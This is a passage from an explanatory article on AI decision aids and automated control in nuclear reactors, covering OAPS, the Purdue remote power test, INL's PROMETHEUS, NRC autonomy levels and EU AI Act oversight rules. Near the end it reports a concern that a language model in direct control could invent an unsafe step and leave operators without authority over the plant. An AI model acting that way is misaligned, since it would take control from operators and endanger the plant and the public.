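The researchers tested the program on a simulator with three graduate students, though they later refer to six participants. The students followed procedures for shutting the reactor down. The researchers report that the predicted times agreed closely with the students' actual times, and that questionnaires supported the workload estimates. They didn't compare crews with and without the assistant, so the study can't show whether the assistant saves time or prevents errors.

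### Advice for a process that can wait

OAPS, developed by the French reactor company Framatome, advises on planned changes in power, which are slow enough for people to follow. *The OAPS solution* (Dupré and Grossetête, 2026) compares the system to a satellite navigator that updates its route as the driver moves.

Nuclear plants increasingly have to vary their output because wind and solar generation varies. In many reactors, an operator helps keep the power evenly distributed in the core by adding plain or borated water to the coolant. Boron absorbs neutrons and slows the chain reaction. This takes 5 to 15 minutes to have an effect because the water has to travel through the plant first. An operator who doesn't allow for this delay can overcorrect and make the power swing between the top and bottom of the core.

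The program uses model predictive control. It simulates different sequences of water injections on a model of the plant, picks the best sequence that stays within the operating limits, and recommends its next step. When new measurements arrive, it repeats the calculation. It can respond within seconds if the grid needs a different power level, but it prompts the operator to change the injection at most once every 10 minutes, to avoid overloading him.

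If the operator spends two minutes reading and checking each recommendation, as in the earlier example, he still has eight minutes before the next one. Some of these reactors also change power slowly late in the fuel's life, by only 0.1 to 0.3 percent of full power a minute at most, so a change of 10 percentage points takes about 30 to 100 minutes.

After Framatome's own developers tested OAPS in 2021, two certified operators tried its standard strategy in 2023 on a full simulator belonging to EDF, the French utility. Three newer strategies have run only on a simpler simulator, where one reduced waste water by about 25 percent. Dupré and Grossetête, who work for Framatome, assumed in their demonstration that the user follows every recommendation perfectly. Real operators may be late or disagree, so the actual benefit could be smaller.

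| Aid | Task | People in the evaluation | What the evaluation leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGraph | Find readings on the control screens | 6 graduate students | Whether it helps licensed crews choose what to check |
| NuHF-Claw | Guide operators through procedures | 3 graduate students (6 in a later passage) | Whether crews do better with it than without it |
| OAPS | Advise on planned power changes | 2 certified operators, for the standard strategy | How the newer strategies work with real operators |

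None of these evaluations tested whether a licensed crew handles a fast emergency better with the aid. The Halden and Idaho experiments remain more informative on that question.

### What reactors were using in 2026

American nuclear plants use AI mainly to search and prepare documents, and do not let it operate the controls. Pacific Gas and Electric, for example, announced in November 2024 that it would install an AI tool for searching technical records at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. POWER Magazine's *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* describes another tool meant to speed up the paperwork for reactor licences. In 1989, Uhrig similarly found that expert systems were used mostly outside the control room.

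Research reactors have gone further. In the summer of 2026, Idaho National Laboratory helped to adjust the power of a reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, using cloud computers. Patel (2026) reports in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that this was the first time anyone in the United States had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time.

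Unlike the KOMODO simulations, the test is evidence that a remote computer can control a working reactor. But changing the power of a research reactor in normal operation is much easier than handling an accident at a power station. Controlling a reactor over a network also adds a delay. To guarantee a response by a deadline, engineers would have to prove a limit on that delay and give the reactor a safe way to respond if the connection failed.

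The laboratory has a more ambitious project, PROMETHEUS. In January 2026 the laboratory's director, John Wagner, told Congress that the project would demonstrate a reactor "designed, analyzed, manufactured, and operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention", according to POWER Magazine. He said this could make deployment up to five times faster and save billions of dollars. In February the laboratory announced that it would work with the chip company NVIDIA.

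Two small reactors at the laboratory are to supply data for checking the project's computer models. One is NRAD, a 300-kilowatt research reactor built in 1977. The other is MARVEL, a new microreactor designed to generate 85 kilowatts of electricity, which the laboratory expects to connect to its own small grid in late 2027 or early 2028. The partners also plan to evaluate on-site computers for real-time operation, possibly with direct access to the plant's data and the operators' inputs.

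In July 2026 the US government selected PROMETHEUS to receive $60 million over three years. According to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026), this was the largest investment among nearly 300 projects in the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science. The money pays for work on design and licensing as well as operation, so the amount doesn't show how soon a computer will run a reactor with little human help.

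The government's plans also differ on how much people should do. Wagner spoke of minimal human intervention, but the Department of Energy's published aim for nuclear power, which includes halving operating costs, relies on AI that keeps a person involved. Human review is a much weaker safeguard in operation, if the reviewer has only seconds, than in reactor design, where the reviewer has weeks to find a mistake.

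### Who has to be able to intervene

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023) distinguished four levels of AI use by how much the machine decides. At the first two, a person decides with the machine's help. At the third, the machine decides under human supervision, and at the fourth it decides without human intervention. The NRC expected to examine more autonomous systems more closely. OAPS falls within the first two levels because operators decide whether to follow its advice. A reactor that adjusts its own power under supervision belongs to the third.

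This scale measures authority but not time, so a supervisor with ten minutes to stop a bad command and one with half a second are both at the third level. The NRC's older guidance on manual actions is stricter about time, because it requires a utility to show in a simulator that its crews can finish in the time available. The same test, applied to AI, would show whether a supervisor could intervene in time.

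Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses some of the same problems by requiring designers of high-risk systems to make sure that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, reject its output and stop it safely. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, which would probably cover some uses at a nuclear plant. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

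The article sets no minimum time for oversight. It calls for measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and use, so a designer could argue that a fast controller needs preset limits and a reliable way to shut it off, rather than a person approving each command. A stop button helps only if stopping is safe. Inserting the rods is usually safe, but switching off a controller that also manages the cooling water might not be, unless another system takes over.

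Supporters of autonomous reactors have reasons besides speed. Lee and colleagues point out that companies want to put small reactors in remote places with few staff, and that engineers now spend months tuning the controls of each new design. A rule requiring human approval is hard to apply where nobody may be at the screen. But saving on staff doesn't require a faster response, and a reactor with passive cooling may give a distant crew enough time to decide for itself.

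Xiao and colleagues object to giving language models direct control because a model can invent a plausible but unsafe step and operators could lose authority over the plant. Lee and colleagues share part of this concern, citing tests in which leading models that interpret images and text got only 50 to 53 percent of basic physics measurements right. They chose a small model trained for one task. It avoids vague wording and long reasoning, but it can still output a wrong rod position. If that command pushed the plant past a limit, a separate protection system would have to stop the reactor, just as it would after an operator's mistake.
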